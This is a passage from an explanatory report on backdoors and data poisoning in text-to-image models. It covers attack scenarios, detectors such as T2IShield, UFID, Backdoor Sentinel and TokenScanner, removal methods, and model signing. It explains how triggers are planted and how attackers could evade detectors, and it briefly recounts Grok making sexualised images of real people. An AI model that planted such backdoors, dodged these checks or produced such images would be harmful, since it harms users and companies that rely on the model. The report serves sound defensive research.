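The company would find it difficult to answer the accusation quickly, because it had trained the downloaded model further and people could reasonably suspect that this training caused the problem. If it had kept the original download, it could run the same prompts on both versions and show that the behaviour was there from the start. This wouldn't prove that nobody at the company knew about it, and the attacker might have deleted the original page by then. The company's legal responsibility would be a separate question.

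Huang and colleagues describe this as a possible scenario but did not test it. Their most reliable method, which adds a new entry to the text encoder's dictionary, can't redefine a single word that is already there. An attacker using it would probably need a phrase, such as "happy miners", which fewer participants would type. Backdooring Bias comes closer to the scenario because its attack used two ordinary words to change the race of the doctors depicted.

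The backdoor would also have to survive the company's own training. If the company used the same dictionary method to teach the model about its shovels, the backdoor and the rest of the model would stay unchanged. A method that retrains the denoiser might weaken the backdoor.

The pattern might not come from an attack, since image models also pick up biases from their training data. The clean model, for example, drew many old Chinese people. If a clean model also drew mostly Black miners, the company would have its own bias problem to fix.

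### Planted copies of protected work

A company might try to avoid copyright trouble by training only on pictures it has permission to use. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) examines how an attacker could get around such protections with SilentBadDiffusion, an attack designed to make a model produce images that infringe copyright when somebody types the trigger.

According to *ME* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of attack, the attacker only has to hide poisoned pictures and captions in the dataset before training, and doesn't take part in the training itself. Afterwards, the trigger makes the model generate an image close enough to a protected painting or photograph to cause a dispute.

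Unlike most backdoors in this section, this one can benefit an attacker even if nobody else ever triggers it. Suppose an illustrator plants poisoned pictures in a public dataset, waits for a greeting-card company to train on them, and then types the trigger into the company's generator. The generator produces a picture that closely resembles the illustrator's own work, and the illustrator can accuse the company of copying their work.

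The company could reply that the illustrator had planted the material, but it would need good records of its training data to show this. If it had collected its pictures automatically from the web, it might not know which came from the illustrator. An unusual prompt would also help its case, because ordinary customers would be unlikely to type it.

Companies can run into copyright problems without an attacker. *ME* notes that a popular Pokémon dataset received a takedown notice from The Pokémon Company. An image model trained normally on protected work may reproduce parts of it.

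### What visible failures have cost

Two well-known cases show how much an image generator's output can harm the company behind it, although no attacker had backdoored or otherwise tampered with either model.

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini assistant from making pictures of people after it drew historical figures inaccurately, including German soldiers of the Second World War as people of colour. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for prompts where this made no sense. The pause lasted about six months. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 4% on the Monday after the pause began, though other factors may have contributed.

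The second case involved Grok, the assistant built into the social network X. In early 2026, Grok caused an international outcry by altering photographs of real people, including children, to make them sexual. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and the company restricted the image tool.

Google lost the use of a feature, and Grok lost access to users in two countries. A backdoor with a common trigger could cause a similarly visible failure, but one with a rare trigger might draw no public reaction. A backdoor's victims would have typed an innocent prompt, unlike Grok's users, who had asked for the pictures they got. The public might therefore be more forgiving towards a company that could prove sabotage, but we can't tell from either case.

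### When would an attacker need a backdoor?

An attacker who wants to cause one of these harms can often do it without tampering with a model. The table compares the options.

| Harm | Who must type the trigger | Who would see the picture | A simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted depictions | Ordinary users, by chance | The user, and the audience of any picture they publish | Publish a biased selection of pictures |
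| Political propaganda | Ordinary users, by chance | The same people | Make pictures with a clean model and post them |
| Hateful or sexual pictures | Ordinary users, by chance | Usually one user; more if an app publishes pictures unchecked | Post the pictures directly |
| Brand promotion | Users who name a product | The user and their customers | Buy advertising, or add the brand to prompts on a hosted service |
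| Discrimination complaint | People taking part in a promotion | Participants, then possibly the press | Publish a fake or provoked picture and blame the company |
| Copyright claim | The attacker | The attacker and the company's lawyers | Search for works that the model already copies |

For propaganda, making pictures directly usually works better than backdooring a model, because the attacker can choose the message, caption, date and audience. With a backdoor, the attacker has to wait for strangers to type the right words and then hope they publish the results. The backdoor's main advantage is that the pictures come from real people with no connection to the attacker, so removing the attacker's accounts wouldn't stop the pictures from spreading.

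How many people see a slanted picture depends heavily on who publishes it. One on a newspaper's front page could reach a million people, while a thousand others may be seen only by the people who made them. But an attacker can't easily get a picture onto a front page, and a newspaper's picture editor is more likely than most users to notice something odd.

A backdoor is more clearly useful when the attacker wants to blame a company. If the attacker just publishes a screenshot of an offensive picture, the company can say that it is fake or that somebody typed a loaded prompt to get it. The company can't dismiss a backdoored model's picture so easily, because journalists and customers can type an innocent sentence about miners into the company's own tool and get the same result.

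## Can a backdoor be detected or removed before the model is used?

Defenders can sometimes detect or remove a backdoor before the model is used, but most available detection methods work only when somebody types the trigger, and by then the model is already in use. One 2026 method can check a LoRA beforehand without knowing the trigger, though it also flags about one in nine harmless LoRAs. Removal can work well once a defender has a prompt that sets off the backdoor, but it often makes the model's ordinary pictures somewhat worse.

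The method depends on what the defender can see. A host can watch the model's internal calculations, while an API customer sees only the generated images. An auditor may get a service's logs, and anyone who downloads a LoRA can examine all of its weights. None of these methods checks for malicious code in the package, so detecting that requires a separate scan.

### Watching the model's internal activity

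*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early defence against text triggers. It uses the maps that the denoiser's cross-attention layers make for each token in the prompt, which show where the picture responds to that token. With "a red bicycle in the snow", the map for "bicycle" is strongest where the bicycle is forming, and the map for "snow" looks quite different.

A trigger that takes over the whole picture disturbs this pattern. It has to suppress the other words to get the attacker's image, so their maps start to resemble its own. The researchers call this "assimilation" and measure it by how far the maps differ from their average:

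F = (1/L) · Σ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the map for token i, averaged over the denoising steps, and M̄ is the average of all the maps. A low F means the maps look alike, so T2IShield flags the prompt. A second version detects triggered prompts from how the maps vary together, using a small classifier trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts.

The researchers tested both versions on another 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, with triggers and target images that the classifier hadn't seen. In the table, recall is the share of triggered prompts that the test flagged, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that were triggered.

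| Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Simple distance: precision | Simple distance: recall | Classifier: precision | Classifier: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling (text encoder) | 92.5% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 85.8% |
| VillanDiffusion (denoiser) | 66.1% | 95.8% | 80.2% | 95.0% |

Either check takes about a hundredth of a second, but it needs the maps from the whole denoising process, so it can flag a prompt only after the model has made the picture. The host can still withhold the picture. Precision would be much lower in practice, because half of the test prompts contained a trigger and hardly any real prompts would.

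These results are from 2024 and cover two attacks that usually replace the whole picture. Later tests found a much weaker signal when a backdoor changes only one object. A backdoor that swaps a dog for a cat, for example, doesn't require the model to ignore the grass, the ball and the sunset in the same prompt. *BackdoorDM* compared the maps directly and found clear assimilation with VillanDiffusion, but with EvilEdit the maps for different words remained distinct.

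In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues retested two versions of T2IShield. Across five attacks, the two versions were right 53.8% and 56.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. On EvilEdit, neither did better than guessing.

Newer detectors use other internal signs. NaviT2I hides individual words in the prompt and measures how much the denoiser's activity changes at the first step. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) varies the strength of the cross-attention and measures how the model responds. Liu and Zhang tested both on 15 attack settings. NaviT2I caught 68.1% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 10.3% of harmless ones, while the scaling method caught 52.2% and wrongly flagged 8.4%.

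Liu and Zhang's detector, a version of TokenScanner adapted to check prompts, caught 95.9% of triggered prompts and flagged 3.7% of clean ones. It caught every triggered prompt from SemBD, an attack that responds to a prompt's meaning instead of a fixed phrase. Liu and Zhang ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing. The detector needs either a LoRA file or a clean copy of the base model to compare with the suspect checkpoint.

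Most of this work still uses old versions of Stable Diffusion. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) extends the tests to SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer as its denoiser.

### Comparing pictures from altered prompts

UFID, the detector by Guan and colleagues, needs only the prompts sent to a model and the pictures it returns. If a user asks for a boat on a lake, UFID sends the model that prompt and four copies of it, each with a random phrase such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer" added at the end. A clean model should produce five quite different pictures. If the prompt contains a trigger for one fixed image, the pictures come out nearly the same despite the added phrases.

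UFID turns the pictures into lists of numbers, as FID does, and calculates the similarity of every pair:

score = (sum of the similarities of all pairs) / (n · (n − 1))

Here n is the number of pictures. Five pictures make ten pairs, so an average similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 9/20, or 0.45, and an average of 0.5 gives 0.25. UFID rejects the prompt if the score is above a threshold, which Guan and colleagues set using 20 clean prompts.

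The results are AUC scores. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. UFID scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on models that take no text. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it scored 0.94 to 0.96 against VillanDiffusion, 0.90 to 0.91 against Rickrolling's prompt-replacing attack, and 0.81 to 0.82 against Textual Inversion.

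The main drawback is that every prompt needs five pictures instead of one. On a small model that doesn't use text, the check raised the average time per request from 0.82 to 2.10 seconds. The increase was less than fivefold because the computer can process several pictures together. A customer who pays for each picture through an API would still pay for all five.

UFID also relies on the attacker's pictures looking more alike than ordinary ones, which isn't true of every backdoor. When BadT2I turns motorbikes into bicycles, the bicycles are as varied as the motorbikes would have been. Guan and colleagues found that, for this backdoor, the scores for triggered and clean prompts overlapped almost completely.

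They addressed this by adding a second score for how well each picture matches its prompt, since a bicycle is a poor match for "motorbike". With that addition, the AUC was 0.94 for BadT2I's object swaps, 0.90 for its patches and 0.86 for its styles. *BlackMirror* (2026), a more recent detector, also looks for differences between the prompt and the picture.

Even this might not help the café owner, because her pictures vary and each one shows the latte she asked for, with a rival's logo added. The bias attacks by Naseh and colleagues also produce varied images that match the prompt, so it might not work against them either.

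### Checking a service's logs

*Backdoor Sentinel* is for an auditor who has a host's noise predictions but not its weights. Wang and colleagues found that a backdoor often makes these predictions jump between one denoising step and the next. As the trigger pulls the picture towards the attacker's target, the denoiser departs from its usual gradual course. The auditor measures the jump as:

jump at step t = average of (ε̂ₜ − ε̂ₜ₋₁)²

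ε̂ₜ is the denoiser's prediction at step t, and the average covers every number in the grid. The auditor first calculates the normal jump at each step from 500 clean samples, then flags any prompt whose jump goes above a limit:

limit at step t = μₜ + kₜ · σₜ

Here μₜ is the average clean jump, σₜ is its spread, and kₜ sets how much extra variation the auditor will allow. With a fixed kₜ, false alarms would add up because the test checks many steps. If each of 30 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 26% of clean prompts would exceed at least one limit. *Backdoor Sentinel* therefore allows more variation at the later, calmer steps and less at the early ones, where backdoors tend to show.

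The table gives the test's accuracy, meaning the share of clean and triggered prompts that it classified correctly.

| Model | BadT2I, one-token trigger | BadT2I, sentence trigger | EvilEdit | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 93.8% | 91.2% | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| SDXL | 92.2% | 87.5% | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 76.7% | 85.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

Backdoors made with EvilEdit and DreamBooth are harder to detect, especially in the larger SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has a transformer denoiser that doesn't predict noise in the same way, so the test on that model measured the change in the unfinished picture instead. NaviT2I was right only about 51% of the time there. A detector that works on a U-Net may therefore fail on a newer design.

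Producing the logs takes almost no extra computation, because the denoiser makes these predictions anyway, but they contain evidence of a backdoor only if a customer has typed the trigger. If no customer typed "iced lavender latte" during a given month, an auditor would learn nothing about the rival's logo from that month's logs.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has the model's weights could try to work out the trigger before anyone uses it. Two methods from 2024, Elijah and TERD, do this for models whose trigger is a pattern in the starting noise.

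A BadDiffusion backdoor can be detected because the attack trains the denoiser to output ε + kₜ · r when the noise contains the triggered picture r. Averaged over many random starting grids, the ε term goes to zero and kₜ · r remains. A defender who doesn't know r can start with a random pattern and gradually adjust it until the denoiser responds to it in this way. If pictures made with the reconstructed pattern are all the same, the model probably has a backdoor.

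In a comparison by Guan and colleagues, TERD detected BadDiffusion and a similar attack called TrojDiff with perfect precision and recall, slightly outperforming UFID.

Liu and Zhang point out that neither method applies directly to text triggers. VillanDiffusion's text attack trains the denoiser to predict plain ε for both clean and triggered captions, so it leaves no shift in the noise to reconstruct. Words are also harder to search for than patterns. A program can darken a grey box slightly and check whether the result improves, but a small step from "cat" towards "latte" doesn't produce a word. Stable Diffusion's text encoder has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, which makes roughly 2.4 billion possible two-token triggers, so generating even one picture for each would be impractical.

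### Scanning every word a LoRA could respond to

Liu and Zhang's TokenScanner avoids most of that search by testing one token at a time without generating pictures. It relies on the finished LoRA reacting unusually strongly to the trigger's tokens. This happens if many training captions contain the trigger, because each one pushes the LoRA's weights in a similar direction.

TokenScanner places every token in the vocabulary into four simple prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the token. The text encoder turns each prompt into numbers, and the program calculates how much the LoRA changes what the cross-attention layers do with the token's numbers, h:

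response = ‖ΔK · h‖ · ‖ΔV · h‖

ΔK and ΔV are the LoRA's changes to two weight matrices in a cross-attention layer. ΔK affects which regions of the picture use the token, and ΔV affects what information they get from it. The token's score is the median response over the layers and the four prompts. If the LoRA changes the text encoder, TokenScanner also measures how much each token's numbers change when the LoRA is loaded.

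A high score alone doesn't prove much, because some LoRAs react strongly to everything. TokenScanner therefore looks at whether a few tokens stand out:

concentration = (sum of the 5 highest scores) / (sum of the 20 highest scores)

If all 20 scores are equal, the concentration is 0.25. If a trigger and four related words score 10 each and the next fifteen tokens score 1 each, it's 50/65, or about 0.77. The program compares the result with those of 200 reference LoRAs assumed to be harmless, and flags any LoRA that ranks in about the top tenth. For the text encoder, it uses the largest movement of any token.

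Liu and Zhang tested this on 840 LoRAs that they had backdoored themselves and 840 popular LoRAs from public sharing sites. All were for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family. TokenScanner caught 96.55% of the backdoored LoRAs and flagged 10.95% of the public ones. The backdoored set had 120 LoRAs for each of seven attack settings:

| Attack | Share of backdoored LoRAs caught | Trigger token among the top five candidates |
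|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, objects | 100% | 99.2% |
| MasqLoRA, styles | 100% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, concept hijacking | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| PoisonLoRA, task injection | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| Rickrolling, added attribute | 100% | 100% |
| Rickrolling, replaced prompt | 100% | 100% |

The list of candidate triggers may be the most useful output, because a person can test the candidates by typing them as prompts and looking at the images. For a trigger of several tokens, finding any one of them counted as a success. This is reasonable because most fragments of a trigger, and many words close to it in meaning, also activate the backdoor.

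TokenScanner did better than two other detectors, NaviT2I and GrainPS, even though Liu and Zhang gave those two a prompt containing the correct trigger for each backdoored LoRA. NaviT2I caught 73.1% of the backdoored LoRAs and GrainPS caught 59.9%, but both caught less than 4% of those with PoisonLoRA's concept hijacking.

A full scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds per LoRA, excluding the time to load the model, so a site could check every upload.

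In a small test on the transformer models Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, TokenScanner detected the backdoor every time for three of the four triggers, at a 10% false positive rate. The fourth trigger, "pass=9071", raised the scores of more than 900 other tokens, so the five highest no longer stood out. Comparing the top 1,000 tokens instead of the top five fixed the problem, but the researchers already knew which LoRAs had the backdoor. A defender checking an unknown file wouldn't know that the usual setting had failed.

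### How many alarms would be correct?

Suppose a sharing site has 10,000 LoRAs and 10 of them have backdoors. TokenScanner would catch 96.55% of the 10, which is about 10, and would also flag 10.95% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 1,094:

share of alarms that are correct = 9.7 / (9.7 + 1,094) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would therefore be correct. If the site deleted everything TokenScanner flagged, it would remove ten bad files and the harmless work of more than a thousand people.

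False alarms are numerous because the threshold is set so that about a tenth of the reference LoRAs exceed it. Liu and Zhang also tried a stricter threshold, which caught 84.29% of the backdoored LoRAs and flagged 5.24% of the public ones. In the same example, the site would catch about 8 of the 10 and flag about 523 harmless LoRAs, so roughly 1.6% of alarms would be correct.

TokenScanner would still be useful as a first step, since it reduces 10,000 files to about 1,104 and suggests words to test in each. Making 20 pictures for each file's top five words would produce 110,400 pictures and take a little over six days on one graphics card, at five seconds per picture. Somebody would then have to decide which pictures were suspicious. A harmless LoRA also reacts strongly to its own activation word, so a strange picture might just show the style that its maker advertised.

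The false positive rate also depends on the assumption that none of the 840 public LoRAs has a backdoor. Liu and Zhang count them all as benign because they were popular on public sites, and describe no separate check for backdoors. If any of the roughly 92 that TokenScanner flagged did have a backdoor, the test counted a correct detection as a false positive. Backdoors are unlikely to explain most of the flags, but generating pictures with the flagged LoRAs' top-ranked words would be an easy way to check. It could also uncover the first confirmed case of a backdoored image model in circulation.

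The researchers also trained clean LoRAs with the same settings as the backdoored ones, and TokenScanner flagged none of them, which shows it wasn't just detecting those settings. But public LoRAs are more varied, so the 10.95% figure is a better guide to what a site would experience.

### Attacks and defences under one protocol

*BackdoorDM* ran nine attacks in a common framework and used GPT-4o to answer questions about the pictures, so its results are easier to compare than figures from separate papers. The table shows the five attacks that replaced a dog with a cat in Stable Diffusion 1.5. "Rest of the prompt kept" is how often the picture still showed the other things the user asked for.

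| Attack | ASR | Rest of the prompt kept | FID on ordinary prompts | Time to plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 5.5% | 19.25 | 5 minutes |
| Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 30.3% | 18.44 | 39 minutes |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17.67 | 17 seconds |
| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 60.2% | 38.25 | 44 minutes |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 82.2% | 17.95 | 3.9 hours |

EvilEdit's 61.1% success rate is well below the "up to 100%" reported in its own paper, and it fell to 37.1% when the same attack was scored with an image classifier. Reported success rates therefore depend heavily on the task and the scoring method.

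The attacks with the highest success rates kept the least of the original prompt. If a user asks for a dog on a skateboard and gets a cat on an empty background, the attack is easier for both the user and a detector to spot. EvilEdit and BadT2I succeeded less often but left the rest of the picture unchanged, and UFID and T2IShield were worst at detecting these two attacks in the *Backdoor Sentinel* comparison. A defence can therefore look strong if its designers test it mainly on attacks that change the whole picture.

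*BackdoorDM* also includes four defences, but they can't all be compared on the same task. It tests Elijah and TERD on noise triggers. It tests the other two, T2IShield and a method that makes small changes to the wording of each prompt, on text triggers. A host that wanted to cover both kinds of trigger would need at least two of these defences.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the results above come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector being tested. A real attacker could read the same papers and test a model against the detector's published code before uploading it.

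| Defence | What the defender needs | Must somebody type the trigger? | Test against an attacker who knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Access to the model's internal activity | Yes | None among its main experiments |
| UFID | Prompts and pictures | Yes | Yes, with one attack on a model that takes no text |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Noise predictions and 500 clean samples | Yes | Yes, including an attacker who trains the model to hide the jumps |
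| TokenScanner | The LoRA, its base model and reference LoRAs | No | None |

Guan and colleagues considered an attacker who varies the target images so that UFID won't flag them as too similar. More variety made UFID less effective, but the backdoor soon stopped producing anything like the attacker's picture. The attacker faced this tradeoff because the attack was meant to draw one fixed image of Mickey Mouse. An object swap such as BadT2I's produces varied images from the start, so its attacker doesn't face the same tradeoff.

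For *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues trained a backdoored model to keep its noise predictions steady from step to step. This made the backdoor harder to detect, but it also lowered the quality of the model's images, both with and without the trigger. An attacker would have to choose between hiding the backdoor and offering a model that people want to use.

They also found that a baseline recorded at one guidance setting gave poor results at another. This setting, which most image programs have, controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, and changing it also changes the size of the noise predictions. An ordinary user could cause this problem by accident, but the auditor can fix it by keeping a separate baseline for each setting.

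TokenScanner is the detector that most needs testing against new attacks, because sites could use it to screen uploads, which would give attackers a direct reason to study it. The signal it detects depends on how the attacker trained the LoRA, so its 96.55% detection rate applies to the published versions of these attacks and could be lower for new ones.

### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

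In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Their proofs concern classifiers and rely on cryptographic assumptions.

The first proof covers defenders who can only send inputs and see the answers. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. When an input carries a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's answer. If nobody can forge such signatures, a defender without the key can't find, in any realistic amount of time, even one input on which the backdoored model and the clean one differ.

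The second proof covers defenders who have the full weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple models, which have a layer of random numbers that training never changes. A dishonest trainer picks these numbers in a special way that looks random, and telling the difference would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

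Neither proof covers diffusion models directly. The second doesn't apply to Stable Diffusion, whose layers are all trained on data, or to a LoRA. The idea behind the first could plausibly extend to an image generator behind an API, because a dishonest host could check each prompt for a signature before choosing which image to generate. But someone with the weights might notice the extra components needed for the check.

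The proof also matters more for backdoors triggered by someone who knows a secret than for those triggered by the public. A signature works like the password in PoisonLoRA's task injection. It would be useless for putting a logo on strangers' posters, because no ordinary customer would type a valid signature by accident. A backdoor meant for the public needs a trigger that the public uses, so a tester who tries enough ordinary prompts has a real chance of finding it.

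The theorem also doesn't mean that the backdoors in published attacks are undetectable. TokenScanner caught most of the ones that it was tested on.

### Removing a backdoor

A user who finds a backdoor in a free LoRA can delete the file, since the base model is unaffected. Repair makes more sense for a company that has fine-tuned a downloaded checkpoint on its own pictures and would lose that work by starting again.

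T2IShield finds the trigger by splitting a suspicious prompt in half and generating an image from each half. If one half gives nearly the same image as the whole prompt, the trigger is probably in that half, and the program splits it again. This took about 39 seconds per prompt and had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 86.4%. The method would struggle with a backdoor that needs both "president" and "writing", because a split between the two words would deactivate the backdoor.

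Wang and colleagues then used existing editing tools to make the model treat the trigger as an empty phrase. Refact, which edits the text encoder, cut the average attack success rate from 97% to 1%. UCE, which edits the cross-attention layers, cut it to 20% and barely brought the images closer to what a user would have wanted.

*Backdoor Sentinel* doesn't need to know which words are the trigger. It takes one prompt that set off the backdoor and has a language model write 100 longer versions that keep the original wording, so the trigger must be somewhere in each. A separate model, which only has to behave normally on these prompts, makes a clean picture for each one. The repair then retrains the backdoored model on two goals:

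loss = ‖ε̂(clean picture) − ε‖² + λ · cos(ε̂(clean picture), ε̂(attacker's picture))

Each ε̂ is the noise the model predicts from a noisy copy of the picture and the triggered prompt. The first part teaches the model to denoise the clean picture properly even when the prompt contains the trigger. The second part pushes the model's predictions for the clean picture and the attacker's picture apart, and λ sets how strongly. The repair concentrates on the steps where the jumps appeared and takes about three minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

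Wang and colleagues compared the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. All the FID scores below are for prompts without the trigger.

| Attack | FID before repair | FID after UCE | FID after Backdoor Sentinel | ASR before repair | ASR after Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 39.27 | 128.50 | 43.52 | 100% | 0% |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 41.19 | 46.67 | 46.62 | 100% | 0% |
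| EvilEdit | 36.28 | 112.40 | 44.36 | 46.8% | 4% |
| DreamBooth | 54.80 | 73.27 | 35.11 | 92.9% | 2% |

*Backdoor Sentinel*'s repair worsened image quality for three of the four attacks, raising the FID by between 4 and 8 points. The fourth attack, DreamBooth, had already damaged the model, and the repair undid much of that harm. Because of this improvement, the average FID across all four attacks is almost the same after the repair as before (42.40 and 42.89).

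UCE did much more damage, particularly with EvilEdit. That backdoor makes "beautiful dog" produce a zebra, and erasing the phrase removes the zebra without bringing back the dog. *Backdoor Sentinel* avoids this because its clean pictures show the model what a beautiful dog should look like.

Refact hardly changed the FID, but how well it removed the backdoor depended on the trigger. It cut the attack success rate to 0.5% for BadT2I's one-token trigger and left it at 74.5% for the sentence trigger. This may explain why Refact looked so effective in the T2IShield experiments, where most triggers were single characters or words.

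The researchers tested a repair of the one-token BadT2I backdoor by putting the trigger into the same prompt up to five times. Only about 0.1% of the images showed the attacker's target, which suggests that the repair removed that backdoor quite thoroughly. But a checkpoint that several parties have handled may contain other backdoors, and this repair can't remove them until someone finds a prompt that triggers each one.

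## Who is responsible for checking a model, and what can they verify?

Responsibility for checking a model is split between its developer, the companies that distribute it and the business that uses it. None of the laws described below clearly requires any of them to test an ordinary image generator for backdoors. A buyer can check quite reliably that a file came from a particular publisher, but confirming which data and earlier models the publisher used is much harder. The buyer can also test whether the model behaves as described, but can't prove that it does.

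### What a signature proves

Suppose PaperLantern, the imaginary studio from the hosting example, made the café owner's watercolour add-on. A dishonest employee trained the rival's logo into it, and the studio published the file without noticing. PaperLantern signs everything it releases, so the café owner checks the signature first.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such signatures from an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing program calculates a hash, or fingerprint, for every file in the package. It lists the hashes and signs the list with PaperLantern's private key, a secret number that only the studio should have. The café owner's computer then recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

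Suppose an employee at a studio adds a backdoor to a model before the studio signs the list of the model's hashes. A user later checks her copy against that list. The check would fail if anyone had changed even one weight after the signing, but nobody has, so it succeeds. When she types "iced lavender latte", the backdoor still puts a rival's logo in the image.

A hash without a signature protects her less, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash she would check it against. The attacker can't sign the new list of hashes as PaperLantern without the studio's key. A signature would also expose someone who had taken over an abandoned account name, because they wouldn't have the key either.

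She also has to know whose signature to expect. A stranger could upload a tampered copy under a similar name and sign it with their own key, and the signature would be valid. The OpenSSF tool therefore requires the publisher's identity or certificate when it checks a file. One of its signing methods, Sigstore, lets publishers sign by logging in to an existing account, so they don't have to protect a key for years. However, someone who steals the login might be able to sign as the publisher.

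A model's publisher may not be its developer. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Its example of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Customers check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check shows that they have the file NVIDIA published. It doesn't by itself show that NVIDIA received that file from Meta.

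Adoption of model signing is still uneven. In a July 2026 interview on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, Mihai Maruseac said that Kaggle's software signs models during upload and its servers verify them. Maruseac leads OpenSSF's working group on AI and works on security at OpenAI. He hopes libraries such as PyTorch will one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification, which would protect people who never run the check themselves.

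Hugging Face also lets publishers sign each commit, a saved change to a repository. Its *Pickle Scanning*, an old documentation page that describes safetensors as an experiment, warns that a signed commit guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. But it then tells readers who know and trust the signer that it's "pretty safe to assume that you can trust the file". Following that advice would not have protected the café owner, because PaperLantern was honest and still published a backdoor.

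### What the model was made from

A software company often keeps a bill of materials, a list of the components in its product. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both can now describe AI models and datasets as well as ordinary software. A list for the watercolour add-on could name the base model and its exact revision, the set of training pictures, the training software and the licences.

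Such a list is most useful after investigators find a backdoor in a base model, because a company with good lists can search them for every product that uses the model. Maruseac describes doing this with GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that stores these records and can show which models depend on a particular dataset. But the list has to be honest and complete. If a hobbyist merges three LoRAs and forgets to record the one with the backdoor, the list will look complete but omit it.

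*OMS model signature and other attestations*, a GitHub discussion by ralphbean, distinguishes the three kinds of document by purpose. Signatures cover integrity and authenticity, bills of materials list the ingredients, and provenance records describe how the model was built. A provenance record might state that a certain training program read a dataset with one hash and produced a weights file with another.

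This could have helped PaperLantern. If the employee had trained the add-on normally and then edited the weights, the published file would not have matched the hash that the training system recorded. If the employee had put doctored pictures in the training set, investigators could have opened that set and found the lattes. Maruseac mentions a real case in which interns tampered with a checkpoint from another intern's training job, so that training restarted from the damaged copy. A signature on each checkpoint would have revealed the change, unless the interns could also sign checkpoints.

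An auditor may learn very little from even a complete record of a large base model. They could have the full list of training pictures and still miss the few hundred, all truthfully captioned, that create one of the bias backdoors by Naseh and colleagues.

LoRAs are easier to check because their training sets can be very small. If a maker published a LoRA's training pictures, settings and base model, a buyer could look at every picture, train the LoRA again and compare the result with the published version. Small differences between computers might prevent an exact match, but a logo that appears only with the published version would be strong evidence of tampering. Doing the same for Stable Diffusion itself would be expensive.

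The current OpenSSF format doesn't combine all these claims. Maruseac says the group is designing a second version that could hold many signed statements in one file, such as that model B is a compressed copy of model A, or that a model got a certain score on a test. One proposal puts each statement on its own line, but somebody could then delete an inconvenient line and leave the rest intact.

Signed test results would come closest to a claim about how a model behaves, but the signature would only confirm who reported the score. A backdoored add-on can also have an excellent Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality.

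### What Hugging Face and Civitai say they check

Both hubs publish descriptions of their scans, which mostly concern malicious code.

| Check | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses | Scans every file at each commit | Gives a virus-scan result for each file |
| Pickle instructions | Lists the functions that a pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones | Gives a pickle-scan result for each file |
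| Outside scanners | Protect AI and JFrog | None listed in its model documentation |
| Identity of the file | Publishers can sign commits | Lists several hashes and can look up a file by hash |
| Hidden behaviour in the pictures | No check described | No check described |

A file on Hugging Face without a warning has not necessarily passed a scan. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with neither an "ok" nor an "infected" badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. The hub's virus scanner, ClamAV, doesn't cover pickle attacks, so Hugging Face added a separate check for them. The company tells users that they are responsible for deciding whether a file is safe.

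A scanner's label also needs some interpretation. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that the company's scanners first flag models that run code while loading, then check whether that code is malicious. Hugging Face's "Dangerous" label follows different rules, so either company can flag a model that the other passes. JFrog's list of formats it scans for malicious code includes pickle and GGUF but not safetensors.

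Civitai's *Model versions* gives the example of a popular SDXL checkpoint that passed a pickle scan. But the checkpoint is a safetensors file, which contains no pickle instructions. A buyer who sees two "Success" results could easily think Civitai had tested the model's behaviour.

The hashes on that page are more informative, as long as the buyer uses the right one. Civitai lists six kinds. In this example, the AutoV2 hash is the first ten characters of the 64-character SHA-256 hash. Ten characters allow about 1.1 trillion values, which is enough for finding a file in a catalogue but too few to stop a determined attacker from making another file that matches. There is no known practical way to make a different file that matches the full SHA-256 hash.

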